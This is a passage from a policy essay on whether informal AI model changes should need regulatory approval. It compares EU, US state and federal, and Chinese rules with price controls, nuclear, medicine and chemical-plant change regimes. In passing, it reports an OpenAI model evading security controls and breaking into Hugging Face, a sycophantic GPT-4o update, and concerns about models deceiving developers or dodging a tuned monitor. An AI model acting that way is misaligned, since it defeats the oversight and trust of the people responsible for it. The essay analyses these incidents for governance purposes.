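However, most proposals for approval gates are meant to prevent catastrophes, and Grok and GPT-4o caused a different kind of harm. Both cases are good evidence that a model's behaviour can change greatly without a formal decision, but weaker evidence that its ability to do serious damage can change that way. OpenAI's long-horizon model is closer to the danger the proposals are meant to address, because it evaded security controls. A regulator who waited for a launch would not have heard of it. In August 2026, after its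 agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

A rule that covers only formal changes also gives companies an incentive to relabel formal changes as informal. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model", while promoting it as more capable than GPT-4o. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promises only one detailed technical report per model family. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very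 differently from the original.

These labels affected only voluntary promises, and the companies may have chosen them for ordinary commercial reasons. But if a new name meant waiting for a regulator, companies would have a stronger motive to avoid new names. The same temptation existed under the wartime wage order, which covered pay rises that came about by agreement "or otherwise".

A regulator also cannot safely leave companies to decide which informal changes are important enough to report. OpenAI says it expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it would not have reported the update under a rule that covered only major changes.

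### Reasons to leave them out

Most informal changes are probably harmless, though nobody has published a reliable count. Cases like those above attract attention because something went wrong, and companies rarely publish accounts of prompt edits that worked. Such cases can show that informal changes sometimes do harm, but they are too skewed a sample for estimating how often.

If harmful changes are rare, a review of every change will mostly delay good ones. Take the earlier example of five companies that make 1,250 routine changes a year, and suppose that one change in 250 is harmful, or five in all. Suppose also that reviewers catch four of those five and wrongly stop 5% of the rest. They would wrongly stop

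(1,250 − 5) × 0.05 ≈ 62 changes

Only four of the 66 changes they stopped would be harmful. These rates are all invented, but when harmful changes are rare, even a fairly accurate review stops many more harmless changes than harmful ones.

If every change needed approval, urgent repairs would also have to wait. When OpenAI edited the system prompt on that Sunday night, it was reducing a harm already under way. It would have had to get a regulator's approval that night or leave the flattering model running. In July 2025 xAI also changed Grok 4's prompt after finding that the model looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own (Willison, 2025). A decision within a month, which was fast for the wartime wage boards, would have been far too slow for either repair.

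A broad duty may also fail to give engineers fair warning. Suppose the law required approval for any change that "materially affects" a model's behaviour. Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's staff had good test results, satisfied trial users and a few uneasy colleagues. They could honestly have concluded that the update was not material. Punishing them would be harsh, but if the regulator accepted every honest mistake, careless companies could claim to have made one too. Companies might also discourage testers from recording their doubts. That would be a serious loss, because OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers is one of the most useful parts of its account.

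OpenAI also cites its long-horizon model to argue that it has to use a new model on a small scale, under monitoring, to find the remaining faults, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is a good argument against a gate that bars all use of a model until tests have proved it safe, but a weaker one against a gate that permits a small monitored trial and requires approval before more people get access. OpenAI followed roughly those steps, but it decided for itself when the model was safe enough to return.

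### Safe harbours and emergency repairs

A regulator could reduce these burdens with safe harbours that permit some kinds of change in advance, as the wartime wage board did for some pay rises. A safe harbour could sensibly cover restoring a version that reviewers had already approved, which would have included OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. Another could cover spelling corrections in a prompt.

A safe harbour is harder to define by the size or type of a change. An exemption for routine personality updates would have let the flattering version of GPT-4o through, and an exemption for short prompt edits would have covered Grok's. To exclude harmful changes, the regulator would have to define the safe harbour partly by effects. The company would then have to test a change to find out whether it was exempt, which would use up some of the time the exemption was meant to save. Even a return to an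 earlier setup can go wrong if the surrounding system has changed. According to xAI, Grok failed in July 2025 because discarded instructions had come back into use.

The law could let a company make urgent repairs at once and seek approval afterwards. The company might have to report each repair within a day and undo it if the regulator objected. OpenAI could then have edited its prompt that Sunday night without waiting. But a company might call almost any change a repair. Before the July incident, Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", so to him an instruction to be less politically correct fixed a fault.

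The law could limit emergency repairs to changes that restrict a model, such as blocking a type of request, removing a tool or suspending access. That would exclude Musk's kind of repair, but it might also exclude OpenAI's, since telling a model to flatter people less changes its manner without restricting what it can do. Later review also comes too late for anyone a bad repair has already harmed.

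OpenAI's adjustments to its monitor were neither an emergency nor clearly harmless. The company had a set of replayed failures, and a regulator could let it adjust the monitor without applying each time, as long as the monitor still caught as many of those failures as before. This would give OpenAI a clear limit. But the company could end up tuning the monitor to those failures while the model found new ways to misbehave.

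## How AI laws define a change that counts

A regulator that wanted to cover informal changes would have to define them in law. Several AI laws already define which changes to a model count, but most use the definition to determine when a developer must notify an authority or publish a report, not when it must ask permission. A legislature that wanted an approval gate would probably still start from these definitions.

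### Compute totals in the European Union

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, as described earlier. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before a large pre-training run, so they may have to give notice before training starts. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

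The guidelines count the original developer's later training as part of the same model's life. A developer that has notified the Commission about a model therefore doesn't have to do so again after each further round of training, but it must keep assessing and reducing the model's risks for as long as the model is on the market.

The guidelines set a different test for firms that modify someone else's model. Such a firm becomes a provider, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the firm would have to use more than 3 × 10²⁵. When the firm can't find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative, so it could make exceptions in unusual cases. The test is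 easy to apply, but it measures how much compute a change takes rather than what the change does, so a firm could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute and stay below the cutoff.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes much closer to an effect test. A company that signs must give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and must update the report when it has reason to believe the explanation no longer holds. Such reasons include further post-training, new tools and more compute per answer, if they materially change what the model can do. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it offers the changed model to customers. It must also update the reports on its most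 capable models at least every six months.

These triggers cover several of the informal changes that a training-compute threshold misses. However, the company decides whether its explanation still holds, and it can release the changed model without the AI Office's approval.

### "Substantially modified" models in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The developer must publish it on its own website, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The report is due by the time of release, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), but no official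 has to read it first.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General write rules on key definitions, but the final law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A developer unsure whether an update counts has to decide for itself, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, which it misjudged.

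The law also covers some use inside companies. Mayer Brown writes that a large developer's published safety framework must address how it assesses risks before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. Large developers must also submit rolling summaries of their internal risk assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The state may therefore learn about a model that the company never releases, though only in summary. Developers with revenue below $500 million have lighter reporting duties, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

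New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 are similar to California's law, and neither is an approval gate. In its June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, OpenAI describes the three state laws as sharing common requirements. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and replies that the building blocks OpenAI lists, including the state laws and the European code, do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A developer therefore can't assume that an update that needs no report in California needs none elsewhere.

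### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Large developers must also comply with the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53. In February 2026, this requirement led to a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) presents as the most capable model yet for writing software with little supervision. The dispute was about which safeguards the release required, not whether it counted, because GPT-5.3-Codex was a new named model with a published safety report.

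Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving the company, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore the law.

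OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework to mean that high cyber capability alone does not always require the extra safeguards. As of early December 2026, no public ruling on the allegation was known.

OpenAI may well have meant the framework that way from the start. But it clarified this in a document released with the model, when a stricter reading could have delayed the launch. A law that enforces a company's own promises needs someone outside the company to interpret ambiguous ones, preferably before the release that depends on them.

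### Two uses of one phrase in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced that July, would create national rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" by the developer. This aggregation rule adds connected steps together so that a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work. It would count all twelve rounds of fine-tuning in the earlier example toward one total, whereas the MIRI draft treaty would count each round separately.

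The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a risk assessment necessary. Its examples are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding a feature, which all concern how people get or use the model. If a developer retrains a model and offers it under the same name, with the same terms and features, the model has changed but arguably its deployment has not. The extra training would count towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but might not require a new report.

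A regulator could try to close this gap. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications. A court might object if the criteria covered changes that didn't affect deployment. Congress could avoid the problem by expanding the definition to include significant changes in a model's abilities or safeguards.

A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. "Deploy" means making the model available to third parties, so internal use doesn't trigger the report. However, large developers would normally have to send the government a summary of risks from internal use every three months.

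One provision bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement, which the company must renew every year, contains only its names, addresses, owners and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the provision gives officials no power to refuse a statement because they object to a planned model.

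The largest developers would face a broader trigger. An outside verifier would have to assess them at least every six months, and report within seven days if it found that "emergent model capabilities, or material changes to a frontier model" had invalidated its earlier favourable finding. This trigger depends on a change's effect, so it could cover retraining, a new tool or a loosened filter even if the company announced nothing, provided that the verifier learned of the change.

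### The power to stop a model

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. A developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get a decision within 14 days. Developers would not normally need permission, but while an order was in force they would need the Secretary or a court to agree before they could resume restricted work early.

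An order would also apply, unless it provided otherwise, to versions of the model that the developer had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. A developer couldn't avoid an order by retraining the model and renaming it. The Secretary could also make a restriction depend on specified safeguards. If Lutnick had used such an order for Fable 5 in June, he could have stated in writing whether Anthropic needed permission to loosen the new filter.

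Officials, including the president, could use only this procedure to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent another letter like the Fable letter if the government cited that risk, but an official who cited ordinary export concerns might still be able to use the older powers.

The bill's compute threshold is another weakness, because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, developers will need only about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now to match a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover the new model.

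### What Congress may do next

The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, first released its provisions in June in a 269-page draft that they later split into 11 bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

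The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. On 19 November she released a summary under which stronger state laws would survive, whereas the July text would bar new state duties on developers in the areas it covers (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Ten days later she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December (Keith,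 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the old Congress ends, it has to start again in the new one, so the July definition may not survive.

Rival bills would go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems or continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. An informal change could give a model one of these abilities, so the definition covers more than a list of new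 products would. The pause is a temporary ban, not an approval gate, although Congress could later give the new agency the power to approve models.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act seems closer to an approval gate. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards were in place, and would punish employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled technical safeguards. Punishing the deployment of "unauthorised" systems implies that somebody must approve them. The offence of disabling safeguards could cover an engineer who switched off a filter without telling anyone, an informal change that most other bills do not mention. It would cover loosening a filter only if that counted as disabling it.

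The companies' blueprints also differ on approval. OpenAI would require a government evaluation before release, but Khan points out that the evaluator couldn't block the model and that the company could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. Anthropic would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That is a fair criticism of the state laws, which mostly require companies to describe and follow their own practices. It seems too strong for Anthropic's proposal, because the government, rather than the developer, would judge whether a release passes.

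### Filing before launch in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and a filing before it launches a public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials examine the service, and companies generally wait for them to accept the filing before launching, so the filing is in effect an approval gate at release. The requirement doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

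The duties after launch are lighter. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the Interim Measures apply to these services, a company need only update its filing within ten working days after the filed information changes. Rules from 2018 also require a fresh security assessment when a service adds functions, or when new technology substantially changes the service's power to shape opinion or mobilise people. Retraining that made a chatbot discuss forbidden political subjects would fit that second condition better than retraining that improved its hacking ability, because a test based on effects covers only the effects its drafters had in mind.

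### One update under each law

Suppose a developer gives a released model further training that uses 25% of the original compute. In a test of breaking into a simulated company network, the model's success rate rises from 20% to 40%. The developer keeps the name, adds no features and sends the new version to its existing customers. The result depends on the size of the original run:

9 × 10²⁵ × 1.25 = 1.125 × 10²⁶ FLOP

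2 × 10²⁶ × 1.25 = 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The update takes the smaller model over the American threshold, while the larger one was already above it. Both were above the European threshold from the start. The table applies to a developer that is large enough for each rule to apply, has signed the European code and, for China, offers the model to the public there.

| Rule | Original run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Original run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
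|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No new notice, because it is still the same model | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated risk report before release, because a dangerous ability has materially grown | Same |
| California's SB 53 | Published report, because the model is now a frontier model | Published report if the update counts as "substantially modified", which seems likely |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | No approval; any report depends on each law's definitions | Same |
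| FRONTIER Act, July text | Published report, because the model is now a frontier model | Doubtful, because the developer has not changed how it deploys the model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Banned if the model now meets the definition of superintelligence; the pause could stop the training itself | Same |
| China's filing rules | Updated filing if the filed information has changed; a new assessment only if the model's influence on the public has grown substantially | Same |

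The update has doubled the same dangerous ability in both models. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer of the smaller model clearly has to publish a report, but the developer of the larger one may not have to.

If another firm did the training, it would not become a provider under the EU's guidelines, because 25% is below the one-third threshold. The FRONTIER Act would probably not cover that firm either, since it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself trained a model with the required compute. The original developer might not know about the change.

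The developer could also divide the training into five rounds, each raising the success rate by about 15% of its previous level, from 20% to roughly 23%, 26%, 30%, 35% and 40%. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add up the compute from such rounds but have no rule for adding up their effects, so the developer could argue that no single round was substantial. The European code handles this better because the developer must check whether its last risk report still holds, and that report described a model that succeeded 20% of the time.

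## Sorting changes into approval, notice and record

A regulator can avoid reviewing most changes by dividing them into three classes. Some need approval, some need only notice, and for the rest the company keeps a record that an inspector can ask to see. The hard part is deciding which class a change belongs to. The American wage and price controls of 1971–74 sorted changes mostly by company size, while the rules for medicines, nuclear plants and chemical plants sort them by what the change does.

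### The freeze and the three tiers

On 15 August 1971 President Nixon froze most American wages, prices and rents for ninety days. Bosworth (1972), in *Phase II*, written while the controls were still running, explains that the freeze gave officials time to design a longer programme and kept companies from raising prices in anticipation, as they had before the Korean War controls. Officials had little sorting to do because they allowed almost no rises. Only about 2,500 of the country's 11.6 million businesses asked for relief from the price freeze, according to Financial History (2021). One of the few exemptions allowed pay rises for recently promoted people.

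Phase II began on 14 November 1971 and lasted until January 1973. A Pay Board ruled on wages and a Price Commission on prices. Above them, a Cost of Living Council decided which companies and pay settlements belonged in each of three tiers.

| Tier | Companies, by annual sales | Pay settlements, by workers covered | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 million or more | 5,000 or more | Get approval before a rise |
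| II | $50 million to $100 million | 1,000 to 5,000 | Report rises afterwards |
| III | Less than $50 million | Fewer than 1,000 | File nothing, but obey the same standards and accept audits |

A company in the top tier had to apply 30 days before a planned price increase and wait for the commission's approval. *Controls and Inflation* (Kosters and Ahalt, 1977) compares the treatment of smaller companies with income tax, because each company worked out for itself what the rules allowed and ran a small risk of an audit. Raw farm products, imports and exports were exempt throughout, and firms with 60 or fewer employees became exempt in May 1972.

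The standards were meant to be simple enough for companies to apply without help. A manufacturer could raise prices in line with its costs, as long as its profit margin stayed below the average of its best two of the three financial years before the freeze. Pay could rise by 5.5% a year, which allowed for 3% productivity growth and 2.5% inflation. But when the government announced the tiers, Time's *The Economy* reported that the economist Alan Greenspan feared many firms wouldn't know whether a price rise was legal, because their figures on productivity and margins were so hazy.

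The pay rules also depended on the size of the rise. According to Kosters and Ahalt's summary of the regulations, an employer had to notify the authorities before giving any rise above the standard, however few workers it covered. A factory with 200 workers could give them 5% without notifying the authorities, but had to file before giving them 8%. The Pay Board spent most of its effort on rises above the standard, even among the largest employers.

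### Fewer cases, and one agreement for a whole company

The top tier contained about 1,500 companies, which accounted for over 30% of sales across all industries and 67% of manufacturing sales. By mid-August 1972 the Price Commission had decided 4,741 of their requests, or about 17 a day. The wartime wage board had received about 430 voluntary applications a day. The comparison is rough because the two bodies judged different things, but tiering left the commission with a manageable number of cases.

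The commission granted 93% of the requests for price rises. Bosworth thinks the cost rule was flexible enough for most requests to satisfy it. But companies may also have held back requests they expected to lose, and nobody recorded those, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that the gate had no effect.

About 190 companies avoided applying for each product by signing what the commission called a term limit pricing agreement. Each company promised to hold its average price increase to 2%, and in return could raise the price of any single product by any amount. Together the agreements covered between $150 billion and $175 billion of sales.

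An average leaves a lot of room for individual prices. Suppose a company had sales of $400 million, including $40 million from one product. It could raise its revenue by

0.02 × $400 million = $8 million

and it could take all $8 million from that one product by raising its price 20%. The commission later cut the average to 1.8% and capped the rise on any single product, first at 8% and then at 6%. Under the final limits the company could raise $7.2 million in all, but no more than $2.4 million from that product.

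An AI regulator could similarly approve a year's allowance of change for each developer, so engineers wouldn't have to apply for every update. The allowance would need a separate cap for each dangerous ability, because a model that became much better at hacking and no better at anything else might show only a small average gain across a broad set of tests.

### How companies adapted

Applicants could influence the figures the commission used to make its decisions. At first the commission let each company estimate its own future productivity growth, which it then subtracted from the rise in labour costs. Companies that wanted higher prices gave abnormally low estimates, so the commission switched to a standard figure for each industry. Companies still forecast their own sales, and a pessimistic forecast made the overhead cost of each unit look higher.

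Some companies reportedly raised their list prices without charging customers more, so that they would have a higher base if the rules changed. Kosters and Ahalt report that others had an incentive to let their costs rise, since higher costs could justify higher prices and kept profits below the ceiling. They know of at least one pay rise that an employer apparently granted mainly for that reason.

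Firms can work around a rule that covers only part of a market, as they did with price controls on steel scrap. The controls covered scrap from large firms' own production but not scrap from worn-out goods, because officials couldn't realistically supervise every junk dealer in the country. Some companies reportedly shipped scrap between their own plants to avoid selling at the controlled price in one place and buying at the uncontrolled price in another. Others bartered scrap for scarce steel products.

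Many companies also obtained approvals they didn't use immediately. By November 1972, the commission had approved price increases averaging 3% to 4% on a large proportion of big firms' sales in several industries. Much of the jump in wholesale prices in early 1973 came from companies raising prices to levels the commission had already authorised. An AI developer might likewise collect approvals for future training, which would delay the effect of any stricter rules introduced later.

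### Inflation during and after the controls

In January 1973 the administration began Phase III. It kept most of the standards but abolished advance approval in most industries, and inflation then rose sharply. The government responded with a second freeze and a stricter Phase IV, in which the largest companies again gave 30 days' notice of a price rise and could then go ahead unless the Cost of Living Council intervened. The table uses Kosters and Ahalt's figures for consumer prices, at annual rates.

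| Period | Rule for the largest companies in most industries | All consumer prices | Excluding food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months before the freeze | None | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| First freeze, August to November 1971 | Almost no rises | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Phase II, November 1971 to January 1973 | Approval before a price rise | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Phase III, January to June 1973 | No advance filing; some notice from May | 8.3% | 5.0% |
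| Second freeze, June to August 1973 | Almost no price rises | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Phase IV, August 1973 to April 1974 | Notice, with 30 days for the council to intervene | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Eight months after controls | None | 12.2% | 12.2% |

Overall inflation was almost the same in Phase II as before the freeze, but Bosworth judged the controls more favourably than that comparison suggests. He excluded food, mortgage rates, used-car prices and the repeal of a car tax, some of which had temporarily held the index down in early 1971. On his measure, inflation fell from 5.0% before the controls to 2.7% in their first eleven months. He also estimated, from less than a year of data, that wages were rising 1.5 to 2 percentage points more slowly.

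Kosters and Ahalt, who could look back on the whole period, are more cautious about wages, because many unions had already won large catch-up rises in 1970 and 1971 and had less reason to demand them again. The evidence on prices is somewhat stronger. Prices rose substantially less relative to labour costs than the pattern of earlier recoveries would have predicted. This suggests the controls had some effect, but doesn't isolate the effect of the tiers.

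Kosters and Ahalt argue convincingly that the end of advance approval in Phase III contributed little to the inflation of 1973, even though the two came close together. The surge began with food in December 1972, and food companies still had to file in advance during Phase III. In other industries, costs had risen enough to justify most of the largest price increases under the Phase II rules. Poor harvests abroad, a falling dollar, a boom in most industrial countries and then the oil embargo explain much more of the inflation. The controls may have contributed indirectly, by hiding early signs of inflation from the officials who set monetary and fiscal policy.

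By late 1973 there were widespread reports of shortages. American copper producers could charge no more than 60 cents a pound, while imported copper cost over a dollar. Steelmakers had little reason to make low-profit goods such as baling wire and reinforcing bars, and builders ordered early in case supplies ran out. Booms also cause shortages, but Kosters and Ahalt think the controls made these worse. The problem was that prices were held below what buyers would pay, not that companies were sorted into tiers, so reviewing every company's prices in advance would not have fixed it.

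A fairer criticism of tiering is that it left officials knowing little about smaller companies. Bosworth calculated that if large companies had raised prices as fast as the wholesale index, they would have gained 1.5 to 2 times the revenue the commission had approved. The index may have included list prices that nobody paid, smaller companies may have raised prices faster, or many companies may have broken the rules, but the published figures were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

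### How nuclear plants decide which changes need approval

An American nuclear plant's licence depends on a long safety analysis, which describes the plant and the predicted effects of various accidents. To amend the licence, the operator must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*), the operator can make a change without an amendment if the change does not alter the licence's technical specifications and meets none of eight conditions.

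Four of the conditions require approval if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or severity of accidents and equipment failures that the operator has already analysed. Two more apply if the change could lead to a new type of accident, or to an equipment failure with a new result. Another protects the design limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The last applies if the operator departs from the calculation method used in the safety analysis.

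These conditions don't depend on how large or expensive the change is. An expensive new pump that works like the old one might need no approval, while a small change to a control setting might need it. The rule also covers changes to procedures. It covers tests that would run equipment outside the conditions in the safety analysis too, so the operator can't avoid the rule by calling a change an experiment.

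The operator applies the conditions itself, but for every change it makes without an amendment, it must write down why none of the eight applied. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of procedures and tests for five years. At least every two years, it must send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the reasoning. The AI companies in the earlier cases had no comparable duty to explain in writing why a prompt edit or another round of training could go ahead without review.

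The difficulty is defining "minimal". Before 1999 the rule used the vaguer idea of an "unreviewed safety question", which NRC staff proposed to drop (NRC, 1999). A draft explanation of the new rule treated an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it was no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit. In a letter published by the NRC, the commission's advisers objected that nobody had properly justified the 10% figure, and they asked for a fuller account of how it would apply to a series of small changes.

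The arithmetic supports their concern. Suppose the calculated consequence of an accident is 50 and the limit is 100. The first change can add 5, which is 10% of the gap, the next can add 4.5, and so on. After ten such changes the value is

100 − 50 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 83

The consequence would have risen by about two-thirds without anyone approving it. The draft included another guideline value that might have stopped the series sooner. But under the final rule, the operator still updates the safety analysis after each change, and so compares the next change with the plant as already modified. An AI regulator could prevent the same drift by comparing each update with the last version it approved.

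In July 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen the rule. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), operators could use numerical estimates to show that an increase in risk was minimal. They could also change some calculation methods that now need NRC review, if they had an acceptable programme for checking the new methods. Numerical estimates would make "minimal" less of a guess. Letting operators change their methods seems riskier, because a company that chooses how to measure a risk can often influence the answer. An AI developer could do the same by replacing a hacking test that its new model had failed.

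### Medicines and medical software

The European Union's system for changes to approved medicines comes closest to the three classes of approval, notice and record. Under the European Commission's Regulation 1234/2008, a company must get approval before making a major change, which is one that may significantly affect a medicine's quality, safety or efficacy, such as selling it for a new disease. The company can make a change with little or no effect, such as a new company address, at once, and usually reports it within a year. For anything in between, the company notifies the authority first and can proceed if it hears no objection within 30 days.

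The company classifies a change first, and the authority can disagree. Published guidelines list many kinds of change and their categories, so the company can often look up the category instead of arguing about whether a change is significant. Unlisted changes normally go in the middle category. That default is sensible for AI too, because the authority would hear about new kinds of change before they reached users but wouldn't have to approve them all.

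The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a different method for medical software that manufacturers expect to keep updating. In 2022, Congress authorized the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. It checks each update against the plan and keeps the test results in its own quality records.

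Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners if the software still found at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed test set. Extending the software to look for heart disease would fall outside the plan, so the company would have to follow the ordinary rules, which require a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

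Such a plan is a safe harbour, like the wartime board's permitted pay rises, but the company drafts it for its own product and the regulator approves the limits. It would suit changes like OpenAI's repeated adjustments to the monitor on its internal model. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because further training on one skill can change others, and no test covers everything such a model might do in the way that a test on lung scans covers a tool that reads them.

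### The bypass pipe at Flixborough

In March 1974 the staff of a chemical works at Flixborough, in the east of England, found a crack in one of six linked reactors. They removed the reactor and connected its neighbours with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. The openings on either side were 28 inches wide and at different heights, but the pipe was 20 inches wide and had a bend. Nobody properly calculated the forces on it, and the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. On 1 June a cloud of flammable vapour escaped and exploded, killing 28 people.

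The official inquiry blamed the failure of the bypass. Some engineers have since argued that another part failed first, but the company had clearly installed the bypass without a proper engineering review. Staff had treated it as a plumbing job to get the plant running again. A rule that covered only permanent alterations, or only redesigns formally approved by managers, might have missed it.

The American Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 rule on highly hazardous chemicals requires employers to have written procedures for any change to a process's chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The requirement to consider how long a change will last makes it explicit that the rule covers temporary changes. The employer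 doesn't need the government's approval, but inspectors can check whether it followed its procedures.

The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which means a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A worker can swap a worn valve for another of the same specification without a review. The Flixborough pipe would not have qualified, however briefly the company meant to use it. Small changes can be dangerous, so it makes sense to base the exemption on whether the new part matches the old one rather than on how minor the job is.

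For AI, replacements in kind would include moving an unchanged model to identical chips and restoring an approved version with its original prompt and filters. A retrained model would not qualify, even with the same name, size and test scores, because nobody can yet write a full specification for a model's behaviour as engineers can for a valve.

| Scheme | Deciding test | Who applies it first | What needs the regulator's approval | Record |
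|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase II price controls | The company's annual sales | The company | Any price rise by a company in the top tier | Quarterly reports from companies above $50 million |
| Nuclear plants | More than a minimal rise in risk, or a new kind of accident | The operator | Changes that meet any of the eight conditions or alter the technical specifications | Written reasons for each change, and a summary every two years |
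| EU medicines | Likely effect on quality, safety or efficacy | The company, using published lists | Major changes | A notification, within about a year for most minor changes |
| FDA change plans | Whether the change fits the approved plan | The manufacturer | The plan itself, and significant changes outside it | Test results in the manufacturer's files |
| US chemical plants | Whether a replacement meets the original specification | The employer | Nothing | Written procedures for managing changes |

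### Choosing a test for AI

An AI regulator could sort changes by the developer's size, as the Price Commission did, but that test suits AI less well than it suited prices. It is easy to apply and keeps the number of applicants low. However, a 3% price rise by a huge company affects far more customers than the same rise by a small one, whereas the harm an AI model can do depends much less on its owner's revenue. A small firm could download a powerful model and remove its safeguards without filing anything, while a large developer would have to apply before correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt.

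Sorting changes by compute would distinguish a spelling correction from a large training run. But it would miss loosened filters and new tools, and it could delay a long run that turned out to make the model no more dangerous.

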